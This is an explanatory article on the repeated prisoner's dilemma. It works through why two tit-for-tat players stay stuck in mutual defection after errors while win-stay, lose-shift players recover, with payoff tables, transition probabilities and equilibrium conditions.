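# Mutual defection in the repeated prisoner's dilemma: why tit-for-tat gets stuck and win-stay, lose-shift recovers

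## What are tit-for-tat and win-stay, lose-shift?

Tit-for-tat and win-stay, lose-shift are two rules for playing the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which the same two players choose in each round whether to cooperate or defect. A tit-for-tat player cooperates in the first round and then copies the partner's previous move. Win-stay, lose-shift players repeat their own previous move if it earned a high payoff and change it if it earned a low one. Two players using the same rule cooperate until one makes a mistake. If both defect in a round, however, two tit-for-tat players keep defecting, while two win-stay, lose-shift players return to cooperating in the next round. Economists, biologists and political scientists have studied both rules for decades, mostly to understand how cooperation can arise and last among self-interested individuals.

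### The game and its payoffs

Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher devised the prisoner's dilemma at the RAND Corporation in 1950. Two players simultaneously choose to cooperate (C) or defect (D). A player receives T for defecting on a cooperator, R for mutual cooperation, P for mutual defection, and S for cooperating with a defector, where T > R > P > S. The usual values are T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0, which Rapoport, Seale and Colman (2015) call "conventional" in *Is Tit-for-Tat the Answer?*

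| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Player cooperates** | R = 3 | S = 0 |
| **Player defects** | T = 5 | P = 1 |

The four possible outcomes of a round are CC, CD, DC and DD, with the player's own move first. DC means the player defected and the partner cooperated, which gives the player a payoff of 5.

In a single round, a player scores more by defecting, whatever the partner does. If the partner cooperates, defecting scores 5 and cooperating scores 3. If the partner defects, defecting scores 1 and cooperating scores 0. Both players can work this out, so both defect and score 1 each, although they could have scored 3 each by cooperating.

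For the repeated game, theorists also require 2R to be greater than T + S. Imhof, Fudenberg and Nowak (2007) explain in *Tit-for-tat or win-stay, lose-shift?* that without this condition, two players could earn more by taking turns exploiting each other than they would from steady cooperation. With the usual numbers, taking turns earns each player 5 and 0 in alternate rounds, an average of 2.5 per round, while steady cooperation earns 3.

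Repetition changes the problem because a player can now make the next move depend on what the partner just did. The number of rounds matters, however. If both players know that the game lasts exactly 200 rounds, then round 200 is an ordinary one-round dilemma and both defect in it. Nothing they do in round 199 can alter that, so they defect in round 199 as well, and the argument runs all the way back to the first round. (Real people mostly ignore this. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma*, they play long games of known length much as they play games of unknown length, except in the last few rounds.)

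Theorists usually avoid the backward argument by assuming that after every round there is some probability w of another one. Take a player whose partner uses tit-for-tat, and add up the expected payoffs:

- Cooperating in every round earns 3/(1 − w).
- Defecting in every round earns 5 once and then 1 in each later round, which comes to 5 + w/(1 − w).
- Alternating between defection and cooperation earns 5, 0, 5, 0 and so on, which comes to 5/(1 − w²).

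At w = 0.9, always cooperating scores 30 in total, always defecting scores 14, and alternating scores about 26.3. Cooperation is the best reply whenever w is above two thirds. Below that, alternating scores more, and if the game is very likely to end soon, always defecting scores most.

Repeating the game does not guarantee cooperation. Against a partner who always defects, the best reply is still to defect, however long the game goes on. More generally, the folk theorem, a family of results in game theory, shows that when future rounds matter enough, the repeated game has equilibria with any share of mutual cooperation from none to all.

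### The donation game

Much of the theory uses the donation game, a simpler version of the dilemma with two parameters. A cooperator pays a cost c to give the partner a benefit b, with b greater than c. A defector does neither. That makes T = b, R = b − c, P = 0 and S = −c. The condition on turn-taking then holds automatically, since 2(b − c) is greater than b − c.

The donation game is a subset of prisoner's dilemmas that excludes the usual payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. In a donation game, defecting instead of cooperating saves c whatever the partner does. With the usual payoffs, defecting gains 2 against a cooperator but only 1 against a defector. So a condition such as "this works if b is more than twice c" has to be restated in terms of T, R, P and S before it can be applied to those payoffs.

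### Writing a strategy as four numbers

A strategy for a repeated game could in principle use the whole history of play. Tit-for-tat and win-stay, lose-shift use only the last round, which makes them *memory-one* strategies. Baek, Jeong and colleagues (2016), in *Comparing reactive and memory-one strategies of direct reciprocity*, write such a strategy as four probabilities of cooperating, one for each outcome the last round could have had. The opening move needs a separate statement. The strategies that matter most are these:

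| Strategy | After CC | After CD | After DC | After DD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-tat (TFT) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Win-stay, lose-shift (WSLS) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Grim trigger | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Generous tit-for-tat (GTFT) | 1 | q | 1 | q |
| Always cooperate (ALLC) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Always defect (ALLD) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A grim trigger player cooperates until someone defects and then defects in every later round. A generous tit-for-tat player still cooperates after an opponent's defection with a fixed probability q.

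If every entry is 0 or 1, there are sixteen possible rules. Only four of them are *reactive*, meaning that they depend only on the partner's last move: ALLC, ALLD, TFT, and (0, 1, 0, 1), which does the opposite of whatever the partner did. WSLS is not reactive because it depends on both players' last moves. It cooperates if they were the same and defects if they were different.

TFT and WSLS both cooperate after CC and defect after CD. They differ in the last two columns, DC and DD.

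After DC, the player has defected on a cooperator and collected 5. A TFT player then cooperates because the partner did, while a WSLS player defects again because 5 is a good payoff. So a WSLS player who happens to defect against a partner who never retaliates will keep exploiting that partner, and a TFT player will not.

After mutual defection (DD), each player has just received a payoff of 1. A TFT player defects again because the partner defected. A WSLS player switches to cooperation because the payoff was low. If the partner also plays WSLS, both cooperate in the next round and mutual defection ends. If the partner always defects, the WSLS player cooperates every second round and averages 0.5 per round, half of what steady defection would have earned.

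Grim trigger differs from TFT only after DC and from WSLS only after DD, and it defects in both cases. Baek and colleagues point out that when players occasionally make mistakes, two grim trigger players end up defecting almost all the time, while two WSLS players cooperate almost all the time, despite the single difference between the strategies.

### What counts as a win

Win-stay, lose-shift is not fully defined until we specify which payoffs count as wins. Posch, Pichler and Sigmund (1998) do this in *The Efficiency of Adapting Aspiration Levels* by giving the player an *aspiration level*. The player repeats a move if and only if its payoff was at least that level. For the rule (1, 0, 0, 1), the level must lie between P and R. With the usual payoffs, a level of 2 works, making 5 and 3 wins and 1 and 0 losses.

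Other levels produce other strategies. If the level is 0.5, a payoff of 1 is acceptable, so the player keeps defecting after DD. The four entries are then (1, 0, 0, 0), which is grim trigger. If the level is 4, even the payoff from mutual cooperation is too low, and the entries are (0, 0, 0, 1). Two such players would alternate between mutual cooperation and mutual defection forever, averaging 2. Recovery from mutual defection therefore depends on players being dissatisfied with P and satisfied with R.

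No aspiration level produces tit-for-tat, because a TFT player switches moves after a payoff of 5, the best in the game, and repeats their move after a payoff of 1. A TFT player also has to know what the partner did, while a WSLS player needs to know only their own last move and whether its payoff was high enough. This is part of the reason people have thought WSLS a plausible rule for animals.

### Where the rules and their names come from

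Tit-for-tat became famous after Anatol Rapoport entered it in the computer tournaments that the political scientist Robert Axelrod ran around 1980, where it came first twice. Anatol Rapoport and Albert Chammah had already studied it in their 1965 book on the prisoner's dilemma, as Amnon Rapoport (a different person), Seale and Colman note.

An earlier form of win-stay, lose-shift appears in statistics, in *Some Aspects of the Sequential Design of Experiments* (Robbins, 1952). It imagines a player with two coins of unknown bias who wins a dollar for every head. The player starts with either coin, keeps it after a head, and switches after a tail. If one coin lands heads 80% of the time and the other 40%, the player ends up tossing the better coin three times out of four and wins 70 cents a toss on average, against 60 cents for someone who picks a coin at random and never switches. In the worst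 case, the rule wins about 17 cents a toss less than always tossing the better coin, while picking at random can win 50 cents less. Robbins also described a sampling rule that does as well as the better coin in the long run, so win-stay, lose-shift is not the best rule even for this problem. The prisoner's dilemma is harder because the other player, unlike a coin, can respond to how they are treated.

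Rapoport and Chammah also identified the rule in the prisoner's dilemma and named it "simpleton". The name "Pavlov" came from Kraines and Kraines in 1989. It alludes to Ivan Pavlov because the strategies adapt by positive and negative conditioning, as many animals do (Kraines and Kraines 1993, *Learning to cooperate with Pavlov*). Their Pavlov was a family of strategies in which a player raises or lowers the probability of cooperating in steps of 1/n, depending on the last result. WSLS is the case n = 1, where a single result settles the next move. Kraines and Kraines (1995), in *Evolution of Learning among Pavlov Strategies in a Competitive Environment with Noise*, call it the "immediate learning" version. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they thought it deserved the name "simpleton" and preferred slower learners with n of 3 or 4. Later authors have mostly used "Pavlov"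 for the n = 1 rule alone, especially after Nowak and Sigmund reported its success in evolutionary simulations in *A strategy of win-stay, lose-shift that outperforms tit-for-tat* (1993).

A fourth name for WSLS, "perfect tit-for-tat", refers to subgame perfection. A pair of strategies is *subgame perfect* if each is a best reply to the other after every possible history, including histories the players would never produce by following their strategies. Imhof and colleagues explain that WSLS meets this standard for typical payoffs and that TFT typically fails it. A TFT player whose TFT partner has just defected once would usually do better to overlook the defection than to retaliate.

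A player who defects once against a WSLS partner and then returns to WSLS gets T and then P instead of R twice. WSLS deters this only if 2R is greater than T + P. With the typical payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, both sides equal 6, so a player who values this round even slightly more than the next gains by defecting. In the donation game, the condition is b > 2c.

### Errors

Two TFT players, or two WSLS players, cooperate forever if neither makes a mistake. Both players open with C, and the entry for CC is 1 in both rules, so every outcome is CC and each player earns 3 in every round. The same is true of two ALLC players, two grim trigger players, or two players using any other rule that opens with C and has a 1 in the first column. The other three entries are never used, so someone watching the match could not tell which of these rules the players were following.

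An *error* changes this. In most of the literature, an error is a failure of execution, in which a player who intends to cooperate defects instead, or the reverse, with some small probability ε on each move. Both players then see the actual move and respond to it, whatever the intention. An error can also be a failure of perception, in which one player misreads the other's move and the two players have different records of the round.

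With an execution error rate of ε, each of the four probabilities p becomes (1 − ε)p + ε(1 − p). At ε = 0.01, TFT becomes (0.99, 0.01, 0.99, 0.01) and WSLS becomes (0.99, 0.01, 0.01, 0.99). Since no entry is now 0 or 1, any outcome can follow any other. Over a long game, the shares of rounds that a pair spends in CC, CD, DC and DD therefore settle to fixed values, called the *stationary distribution*, regardless of the opening moves.

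Even at an error rate of 0.01, two players should expect about four errors in a 200-round match, because they make 400 moves between them. The chance that they make none is under 2%.

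## Why can two tit-for-tat players not leave mutual defection?

Two tit-for-tat players who have both defected in the same round keep copying each other's defection until one of them makes a mistake. Mistakes are also how they usually reach mutual defection, which can happen in a match with two mistakes.

### One mistake, then a second

Suppose Ann and Ben both play tit-for-tat. In round 3 Ann means to cooperate but defects by accident, and in round 7 Ben does the same.

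| Round | Ann | Ben | Ann's payoff | Ben's payoff | |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | C | C | 3 | 3 | |
| 2 | C | C | 3 | 3 | |
| 3 | D | C | 5 | 0 | Ann's mistake |
| 4 | C | D | 0 | 5 | Each copies the other |
| 5 | D | C | 5 | 0 | Each copies the other |
| 6 | C | D | 0 | 5 | Each copies the other |
| 7 | D | D | 1 | 1 | Ben's mistake |
| 8 | D | D | 1 | 1 | Each copies the other |

After Ann's mistake the two players take turns defecting. Ben defects in round 4 because Ann defected in round 3, Ann defects in round 5 because Ben defected in round 4, and without another mistake this would go on forever. Each would average 2.5 per round instead of 3. Imhof and colleagues count this inability to correct mistakes as one of TFT's two main weaknesses, and note that it could not show up in Axelrod's tournaments because the programs made no errors.

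In every alternating round, one player means to defect and the other means to cooperate. If the second mistake is made by the one who means to cooperate, as Ben does in round 7, both defect and DD begins. If it is made by the one who means to defect, both cooperate and keep cooperating. The two mistakes are equally likely, so alternation is as likely to end in DD as in CC.

Now suppose that Ann, in round 9, cooperates by accident. Ben defects in that round, so the outcome is CD. In round 10 Ann copies Ben's defection and Ben copies Ann's cooperation, which gives DC, and they are alternating again. A single mistaken cooperation gets the pair out of mutual defection but not back to mutual cooperation. For that they need a second mistake, and it has to be the right one. (They could also both cooperate by accident in the same round. At an error rate of 0.01 that happens once in 10,000 rounds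 of mutual defection.)

When Ann and Ben both play tit-for-tat, Ben's move in round 2 copies Ann's move in round 1, Ann's move in round 3 copies Ben's in round 2, and so on, so Ann's opening move starts a chain of copies that runs through the whole match. Ben's opening move starts a second chain, and neither chain affects the other. A mistake switches one chain from cooperation (C) to defection (D) or from D to C, and the chain keeps its new value until the next mistake on it. The players are in mutual cooperation (CC) when both chains are C and in mutual defection (DD) when both are D. When the chains differ, the players take turns defecting. Getting from CC to DD therefore takes at least two mistakes, one on each chain, and so does getting back.

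### Mutual defection without any mistakes

Players can also reach mutual defection on purpose. Akin (2012), in *The Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, lists the possible patterns for two TFT players who never err. If both open with C, they stay in CC, and if both open with D, they stay in DD. If one opens with C and the other with D, they alternate between CD and DC. They never move from one pattern to another, so the opening moves determine the whole match.

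Rapoport's version of TFT opens with cooperation. A more cautious variant, usually called suspicious tit-for-tat, opens with defection and then copies the partner's previous move. Two suspicious players defect in every round, although either would answer cooperation with cooperation. A suspicious player and an ordinary TFT player each alternate between cooperation and defection from the start.

Earlier defections can also leave two TFT players stuck. Suppose Ann and Ben have been cooperating, and Ann defects twice in a row to try to exploit Ben, who plays TFT. She earns 5 the first time, but Ben retaliates in the next round, so both earn 1. If Ann then returns to TFT, she copies Ben's defection while he copies hers, and they keep defecting. If she had returned to TFT after one defection, they would have taken turns defecting instead. More generally, two people who adopt TFT just after both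 have defected will keep defecting, whatever caused the original defections.

Akin calls a strategy *firm* if it always defects after DD, meaning the last of its four numbers is zero. If two firm players make no mistakes, then once they reach DD, it repeats forever, whatever their other three numbers are. TFT, grim trigger and ALLD are all firm.

Ending the alternation does not let the players leave mutual defection. Akin considers a player who copies the partner's last move with probability a and otherwise repeats their own, which is the memory-one strategy (1, 1 − a, a, 0). If either player uses it, the pair cannot alternate forever and must settle into CC or DD. Suppose Ann uses it with a = 1/2 and Ben plays TFT. The alternation ends in CC two times out of three if it starts from a round in which Ann cooperated and Ben defected, but only one time in three if it starts from a round in which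 Ann defected and Ben cooperated. Once they are in DD, they stay there, because the last number in the strategy, the probability of cooperating after DD, is zero for both of them.

### The long-run shares

Without errors, the players' first moves determine all their later moves. *Evolutionary dynamics of memory-based strategies in repeated and structured social interactions* (2025) describes the general case: two players with fixed rules eventually enter a cycle, and there may be more than one possible cycle. With errors, they can always escape the cycle they are in. Yi, Baek and Choi (2016), in *Combination with anti-tit-for-tat remedies problems of tit-for-tat*, estimate that this takes on the order of 1/ε rounds, where ε is the error probability.

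For two TFT players, the probabilities of moving from one outcome to another are easy to write down. Take a round that ends in CD. Ann now means to defect and Ben means to cooperate. They both succeed with probability (1 − ε)², giving DC. If only Ann slips, with probability ε(1 − ε), the result is CC. If only Ben slips, with the same probability, it is DD. If both slip, with probability ε², it is CD again. Doing the same for the other three outcomes at ε = 0.01 gives this table:

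| Last round | Next: CC | Next: CD | Next: DC | Next: DD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **CC** | 0.9801 | 0.0099 | 0.0099 | 0.0001 |
| **CD** | 0.0099 | 0.0001 | 0.9801 | 0.0099 |
| **DC** | 0.0099 | 0.9801 | 0.0001 | 0.0099 |
| **DD** | 0.0001 | 0.0099 | 0.0099 | 0.9801 |

Each row adds up to 1 because one of the four outcomes must come next. Each column also adds up to 1. If the four outcomes are equally likely in some round, at 1/4 each, the probability of CC in the next round is 1/4 times the sum of the first column, or 1/4 × 1 = 1/4. The same holds for the other three outcomes, so equal shares persist from round to round. Because every entry in the table is positive, no other set of shares persists, and the long-run share of each outcome is 1/4.

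None of this depends on ε being 0.01. Every column contains one (1 − ε)², two ε(1 − ε) and one ε², and these add up to 1 for any ε. So two TFT players spend a quarter of their rounds in each outcome whether they err once in ten moves or once in a million. They cooperate half the time, and their average payoff is

(T + R + P + S)/4 = (5 + 3 + 1 + 0)/4 = 2.25.

In the donation game the average is (b − c)/2, exactly half of what steady cooperation earns.

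Making mistakes rarer does not help two TFT players, because they depend on mistakes both to fall out of cooperation and to get back to it. If mistakes become ten times rarer, cooperation lasts ten times longer, but so do alternation and mutual defection, so the share of time spent in each stays the same. The average payoff jumps to 3 only when the error rate is exactly zero and both players open with C. *The Optimal Level of Generosity in a Selfish, Uncertain Environment* (Molander, 1985) also shows that TFT's performance "deteriorates drastically at arbitrarily low noise levels".

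Each player in a TFT pair averages 0.75 points less per round than the 3 points from mutual cooperation. Mutual defection accounts for 0.5 of this loss, because it lowers the payoff by 2 in a quarter of the rounds. Alternation accounts for the other 0.25. It takes up half of the rounds but lowers the average payoff in them by only 0.5.

Errors affect a TFT player's payoff far less against an unconditional player than against another TFT player. By the formulas of Imhof and colleagues, TFT averages about 3.01 against ALLC and 1.02 against ALLD at an error rate of 0.01, compared with 3 and 1 without errors. An unconditional player does not copy a mistake, so the mistake's effects die out within a round or two, whereas another TFT player copies it in the next round.

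The figure of 2.25 is for an endless game, and real matches can be too short for it to apply. Two TFT players who open with C start out close to 3 and drift down. The probability that a thread still carries C in round t is (1 + (1 − 2ε)^t)/2, which starts near 1 and falls towards one half. Squaring it gives the probability of CC, and a little algebra then gives the average payoff in round t as 2.25 + x − x²/4, where x = (1 − 2ε)^t. Averaging over a match of 200 rounds gives these results:

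| Error rate | Average payoff over 200 rounds | Average payoff in the long run |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 3 |
| 0.001 | 2.90 | 2.25 |
| 0.01 | 2.46 | 2.25 |

When mistakes are rare and matches are short, two TFT players lose only a modest amount of cooperation. At an error rate ε of 0.01, the cooperation rate drops to 75% by about round 34 and to 57% by round 100. At 0.001, it takes almost 350 rounds to drop to 75%. Whether the trap matters in a particular setting therefore depends on how the number of rounds compares with 1/ε.

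### How long mutual defection lasts

Two TFT players in DD stay there until at least one of them errs. At an error rate of ε = 0.01, the chance of this in any round is 1 − 0.99² = 0.0199, so the average wait is about 50 rounds. For small error rates, it is about 1/(2ε). The wait varies a lot, and more than a third of the time the players are still defecting after 50 rounds.

Leaving DD usually means alternating, as Ann's mistaken cooperation in round 9 showed. Alternation also lasts about 50 rounds on average, since again it takes one mistake by either player to end it. Then the pair goes to CC half the time and back to DD the other half. Let N be the average number of rounds it takes to get from DD to CC. The pair spends about 50 rounds in DD and 50 alternating, and then with probability one half it has to start over:

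N = 50 + 50 + N/2, so N = 200.

This calculation leaves out the rare rounds in which both players err. Including them gives exactly N = 2/ε, which is still 200. By symmetry, a pair also takes 200 rounds on average to get from CC to DD.

Many tournaments use 200-round matches, so a pair that falls into mutual defection halfway through will often finish without returning to mutual cooperation. Pairs that get stuck take longer to recover when the error rate is lower. At an error rate of 0.001, getting from mutual defection back to mutual cooperation takes 2,000 rounds on average, and only about a third of pairs in mutual defection leave it at all within 200 rounds.

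### What it would cost one player to end it

Mutual defection is easy to end if one player is willing to depart from TFT. Suppose that Ann and Ben are in DD, Ben keeps playing TFT, and Ann cooperates two rounds in a row. In the first round Ben copies her earlier defection, so she gets 0 instead of 1. In the second round he copies her cooperation, and both get 3. Ann can then go back to TFT, and they will keep cooperating. Her only loss is the P − S = 1 she gave up in the first round.

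It matters that she cooperates twice. If she cooperates once and then returns to TFT, she copies Ben's defection just as he copies her cooperation, and they alternate. With a probability w = 0.9 of another round after each one, and no mistakes, her options compare as follows:

| What Ann does from DD | Her payoffs | Expected total |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps to TFT | 1, 1, 1, 1, … | 10 |
| Cooperates once, then TFT | 0, 5, 0, 5, … | 23.7 |
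| Cooperates twice, then TFT | 0, 3, 3, 3, … | 27 |

In general, cooperating twice earns S + wR/(1 − w), and staying in mutual defection earns P/(1 − w). Multiplying both by 1 − w and rearranging shows that cooperating twice does better whenever

w > (P − S)/(R − S) = 1/3.

The same condition holds if w measures how much a player values the next round compared with this one, which economists call a discount factor. Unless the game is likely to end soon, then, Ann gains by making the first move. (Alternating does better still when w is between 1/4 and 2/3, but a player who expects a long game should go back to full cooperation.)

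Ann and Ben stay in DD because of the rule they follow, not because of the payoffs. Ben would cooperate the round after Ann did, but tit-for-tat makes each of them copy the other's last defection, so neither returns to cooperation.

In practice Ann may not know that Ben plays TFT, because after a long run of DD a TFT player and an ALLD player look the same. Either type would defect in the round when she first cooperates, so she can tell them apart only in the next round. If she cooperates in both rounds and Ben plays ALLD, she loses 1 point in each, or 1.9 in expectation at w = 0.9. If he plays TFT, she gains 27 − 10 = 17 points. Cooperating in both rounds is therefore worthwhile if she thinks there is more than about a 10% chance that he plays TFT.

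TFT is also not subgame perfect, partly because Ann can do better by leaving it in DD. Kalai, Samet and Stanford (1988), in *A Note on Reactive Equilibria in the Discounted Prisoner's Dilemma*, worked out exactly when two TFT players are each playing a best reply after every history. Their argument starts from the fact that a TFT player ignores their own past moves. If Ann has just defected, Ben will defect next and then copy whatever she does, whether or not he defected in the last round. Her best replies are therefore the same in both cases. But under TFT she should cooperate if Ben cooperated, which starts an alternation, and defect if he defected, which leads to DD forever. Both moves can be best replies only if they give her the same payoff.

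With the usual payoffs, the alternation is worth 5w/(1 − w²) and mutual defection is worth 1/(1 − w). These are equal only if w = 1/4. If Ann has just cooperated, TFT leads her either to steady cooperation, worth 3/(1 − w), or to an alternation in which she defects first, worth 5/(1 − w²). These are equal only if w = 2/3. Since w cannot be both, two TFT players with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 are never in a subgame perfect equilibrium. In the donation game, both conditions reduce to w = c/b, so they are in one only at that value.

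Kalai and colleagues describe an equilibrium like this as "in a sense, accidental". They also show that the problem goes beyond TFT. If one player's moves depend only on the partner's past moves, with no randomness, the only subgame perfect equilibrium that survives small changes in the discount factor is for both players to always defect. This result doesn't apply to strategies that take the player's own last move into account, as WSLS does.

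### Grim trigger

Grim trigger, (1, 0, 0, 0), also has a zero after DD, and two players using it reach mutual defection after a single mistake. If Ann and Ben both play it and Ann defects by mistake, the outcome is DC. In the next round, Ann defects because her number after DC is zero, and Ben defects because his number after CD is zero. Two TFT players would instead alternate between CD and DC after one mistake, and would need a second mistake to reach mutual defection.

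Grim trigger players also have a much harder time getting out of mutual defection (DD). One mistaken cooperation leads to CD or DC, after which both players intend to defect again. They return to CC only if both cooperate by accident in the same round, which happens with probability ε², where ε is the error rate. At an error rate of 0.01, a pair of grim trigger players cooperates for about 50 rounds and then takes an average of 10,000 rounds to return to cooperation.

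| Error rate 0.01 | Two TFT players | Two grim trigger players |
|---|---|---|
| Long-run share of CC | 25% | 0.5% |
| Long-run share of CD and DC together | 50% | 2% |
| Long-run share of DD | 25% | 97.5% |
| Average payoff in the long run | 2.25 | 1.04 |
| Average payoff over the first 200 rounds | 2.46 | 1.52 |

The long-run share of CC for grim trigger is ε/2, so it shrinks as mistakes become rarer. Baek and colleagues call a strategy a *self-defector* if its cooperation with itself vanishes as the error rate approaches zero, and a *self-cooperator* if it cooperates with itself almost all the time in that limit, as WSLS does. TFT is neither, because it cooperates with itself 50% of the time at every error rate above zero.

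When Ben plays grim trigger, Ann cannot end mutual defection in two rounds the way she could when he played TFT. He cooperates only if both players cooperated in the round before. Even if Ann cooperates in every round, he keeps defecting until he cooperates by mistake, which takes 100 rounds on average at an error rate of 0.01. Both then cooperate until the next mistake. Two TFT players, by contrast, stay in mutual defection because neither cooperates first.

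### What follows from a zero after mutual defection

If the last of the four numbers, the probability of cooperating after DD, is zero for both players, DD repeats until someone makes a mistake. If it is above zero for at least one player, the pair will eventually leave DD, but they may not go to CC.

A WSLS player whose partner always defects, for example, leaves DD every second round and never reaches CC.

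Two players can also end up alternating when both have a positive probability of cooperating after DD. Suppose that Ann and Ben play TFT, except that after DD each cooperates with probability q. Their strategy is (1, 0, 1, q), and they make no mistakes. In a round after DD, they both cooperate with probability q², and then they stay in CC forever. With probability 2q(1 − q) only one of them cooperates, and then they alternate forever, because each copies the other's last move. Otherwise they stay in DD, and the same probabilities apply in the next round. They therefore end up in CC with probability q²/(q² + 2q(1 − q)) = q/(2 − q), and alternating otherwise. The chance of ending up in CC is one in three for q = 1/2 and one in nineteen for q = 1/10.

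With q = 1, both players always cooperate after mutual defection, so they return to CC in the next round, as two WSLS players do. But their strategy, (1, 0, 1, 1), still responds to CD and DC as TFT does. If one of them defects by mistake during mutual cooperation, they alternate between CD and DC until the next mistake, without reaching DD, which would return them to CC.

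## How does win-stay, lose-shift restore cooperation?

When one of two win-stay, lose-shift (WSLS) players defects by mistake, both defect in the next round and return to mutual cooperation in the round after that. In this example, Ann and Ben both play WSLS and make the same two mistakes as before. Ann defects by accident in round 3 and Ben in round 7.

| Round | Ann | Ben | Ann's payoff | Ben's payoff | |
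|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | C | C | 3 | 3 | |
| 3 | D | C | 5 | 0 | Ann's mistake |
| 4 | D | D | 1 | 1 | Ann stays, Ben shifts |
| 5–6 | C | C | 3 | 3 | Both shift, then stay |
| 7 | C | D | 0 | 5 | Ben's mistake |
| 8 | D | D | 1 | 1 | Ann shifts, Ben stays |
| 9 | C | C | 3 | 3 | Both shift |

In round 3 Ann gets 5, which counts as a win, so she repeats her defection. Ben gets 0, a loss, and switches from cooperation to defection. Both defect in round 4 and earn 1 each. That is also a loss, so both switch back to cooperation in round 5. Ben's mistake in round 7 leads to the same sequence with the roles swapped.

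Over the first eight rounds, each player earns 19 points, one more than the 18 they earned as tit-for-tat players with the same mistakes. The gap grows after that because the two TFT players enter round 9 in mutual defection and stay there for about 50 rounds on average, while the two WSLS players enter it cooperating.

### Why mutual defection works as a signal

A WSLS player cooperates if both players made the same move in the last round and defects if they made different moves. Two WSLS players always agree on whether their moves matched, so they always intend the same next move. Two TFT players intend opposite moves whenever only one of them has just defected.

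Because WSLS players intend the same move, a round of mutual defection can signal both to start cooperating again. Each sees that both defected and knows that a partner with the same rule is about to switch. Neither has to cooperate first and get a payoff of 0 for a round, as a TFT player would.

Cooperation resumes in round 5 only if both players defect in round 4, so neither can speed up the recovery by cooperating in that round. If Ann cooperates in round 4 because she is sorry about round 3, Ben still defects. Their moves differ again, so both defect in round 5 and cooperation resumes in round 6. Ann earns 0, 1 and 3 in rounds 4 to 6 instead of 1, 3 and 3. If Ben forgives her and cooperates in round 4, Ann gets another 5 and keeps defecting.

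### How much mistakes cost the pair

Since only "same" and "different" matter, two rows describe everything a WSLS pair can do. At an error rate of 0.01 they are:

| Last round | Both intend | Next: CC | Next: CD | Next: DC | Next: DD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Same move (CC or DD)** | C | 0.9801 | 0.0099 | 0.0099 | 0.0001 |
| **Different moves (CD or DC)** | D | 0.0001 | 0.0099 | 0.0099 | 0.9801 |

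The long-run shares follow from counting. With an error rate of ε, the two players together make about 2ε mistakes per round. Nearly every mistake interrupts mutual cooperation and costs the pair one round of CD or DC and then one round of DD. So, ignoring the rare cases in which a second mistake falls within those two rounds, the shares are:

- CC: 1 − 4ε
- CD: ε
- DC: ε
- DD: 2ε

Multiplying each share by its payoff gives the average per round,

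R(1 − 4ε) + εS + εT + 2εP = R + ε(T + 2P + S − 4R),

which is also the formula of Imhof and colleagues. With the usual payoffs it comes to 3 − 5ε, or 2.95 at an error rate of 0.01. Two TFT players average 2.25.

In the donation game, a WSLS pair earns (b − c)(1 − 3ε) to the same approximation, which is 97% of the payoff from perfect cooperation when ε = 0.01.

The average rises towards 3 as mistakes become rarer, reaching 2.995 at an error rate of 0.001. The approximation is too low when mistakes are frequent. At an error rate of 0.1, it gives 2.5, while the exact value is 2.60. The exact formula for the usual payoffs is 2.25 + x²(4x − 1)/4, where x = 1 − 2ε, so a WSLS pair outscores a TFT pair at every error rate below 0.375.

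The opening moves of two WSLS players have no effect on the probability of mutual cooperation from round 3 onward. In both rows of the table, the next moves differ with probability 1.98%, so two rounds after any outcome, the probability of mutual cooperation is 96.07%, exactly its long-run value. For two TFT players, the opening moves still affect this probability dozens of rounds later. A WSLS pair in mutual defection needs 1.04 rounds on average to reach mutual cooperation, against 200 for a TFT pair.

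An accidental defection lowers only the other player's score. When Ann defects by accident, she earns 5 points and then 1, the same 6 points that two rounds of cooperation would have given her. Ben earns 0 and then 1, which is 5 points less than he would have earned. Since Ann loses nothing, we can ask whether she would want to defect on purpose.

### Would a self-interested player follow the rule?

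WSLS is subgame perfect if there is no history after which Ann can gain by departing from it. In games with discounting, it is enough to check departures that last one round, after which Ann returns to the rule. The rule depends only on whether the players' last moves were the same, so there are just two situations to check. As before, w is the probability of another round. These checks ignore mistakes for now.

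*The last moves were the same.* Ben is about to cooperate. If Ann follows the rule, she earns R now and R in the next round. If she defects, she earns T now and P in the next round, and then both cooperate again. Following the rule is better if R + wR > T + wP, which means

w > (T − R)/(R − P).

*The last moves were different.* Ben is about to defect. If Ann follows the rule and defects too, she earns P and then R. If she cooperates, she earns S and then P. Following the rule is always better, because R > P > S.

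So WSLS is subgame perfect whenever w exceeds (T − R)/(R − P). Since w is less than 1, this requires T + P < 2R, the condition given earlier for WSLS to deter a single defection. In the donation game the threshold is c/(b − c).

| Payoffs (T, R, P, S) | WSLS is subgame perfect if |
|---|---|
| 5, 3, 1, 0 | never |
| 4, 3, 1, 0 | w > 1/2 |
| 3, 2, 0, −1 (b = 3, c = 1) | w > 1/2 |
| Donation game, b = 2.5c | w > 2/3 |
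| Donation game, b = 4c | w > 1/3 |

The usual payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 are exactly on the boundary, where the threshold is 1, and mistakes give constant defection an advantage over WSLS. By the formulas of Imhof and colleagues, someone who always defects against a WSLS player averages 3 − 1.5ε at error rate ε, while someone who also plays WSLS averages 3 − 5ε. At an error rate of 0.01, these averages are 2.985 and 2.95. This small gain from defecting means that WSLS is not an equilibrium with these payoffs.

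Mistakes raise the threshold in other games as well. In the donation game with error rate ε, the same comparison gives the condition

w(1 − 2ε)² > c/(b − c).

Errors weaken the deterrent because a player who means to defect does not always produce a mismatch, and the mutual defection that should follow does not always happen. The effect is large at high error rates. In *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive*, Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber designed a laboratory game with a 7/8 chance of another round and a 1/8 chance that any move would flip. Without errors, WSLS would be an equilibrium at both b/c = 2.5 and b/c = 4, but they found that with errors it is an equilibrium only at 4. This is consistent with the condition above, which puts the threshold at b/c = 3.03.

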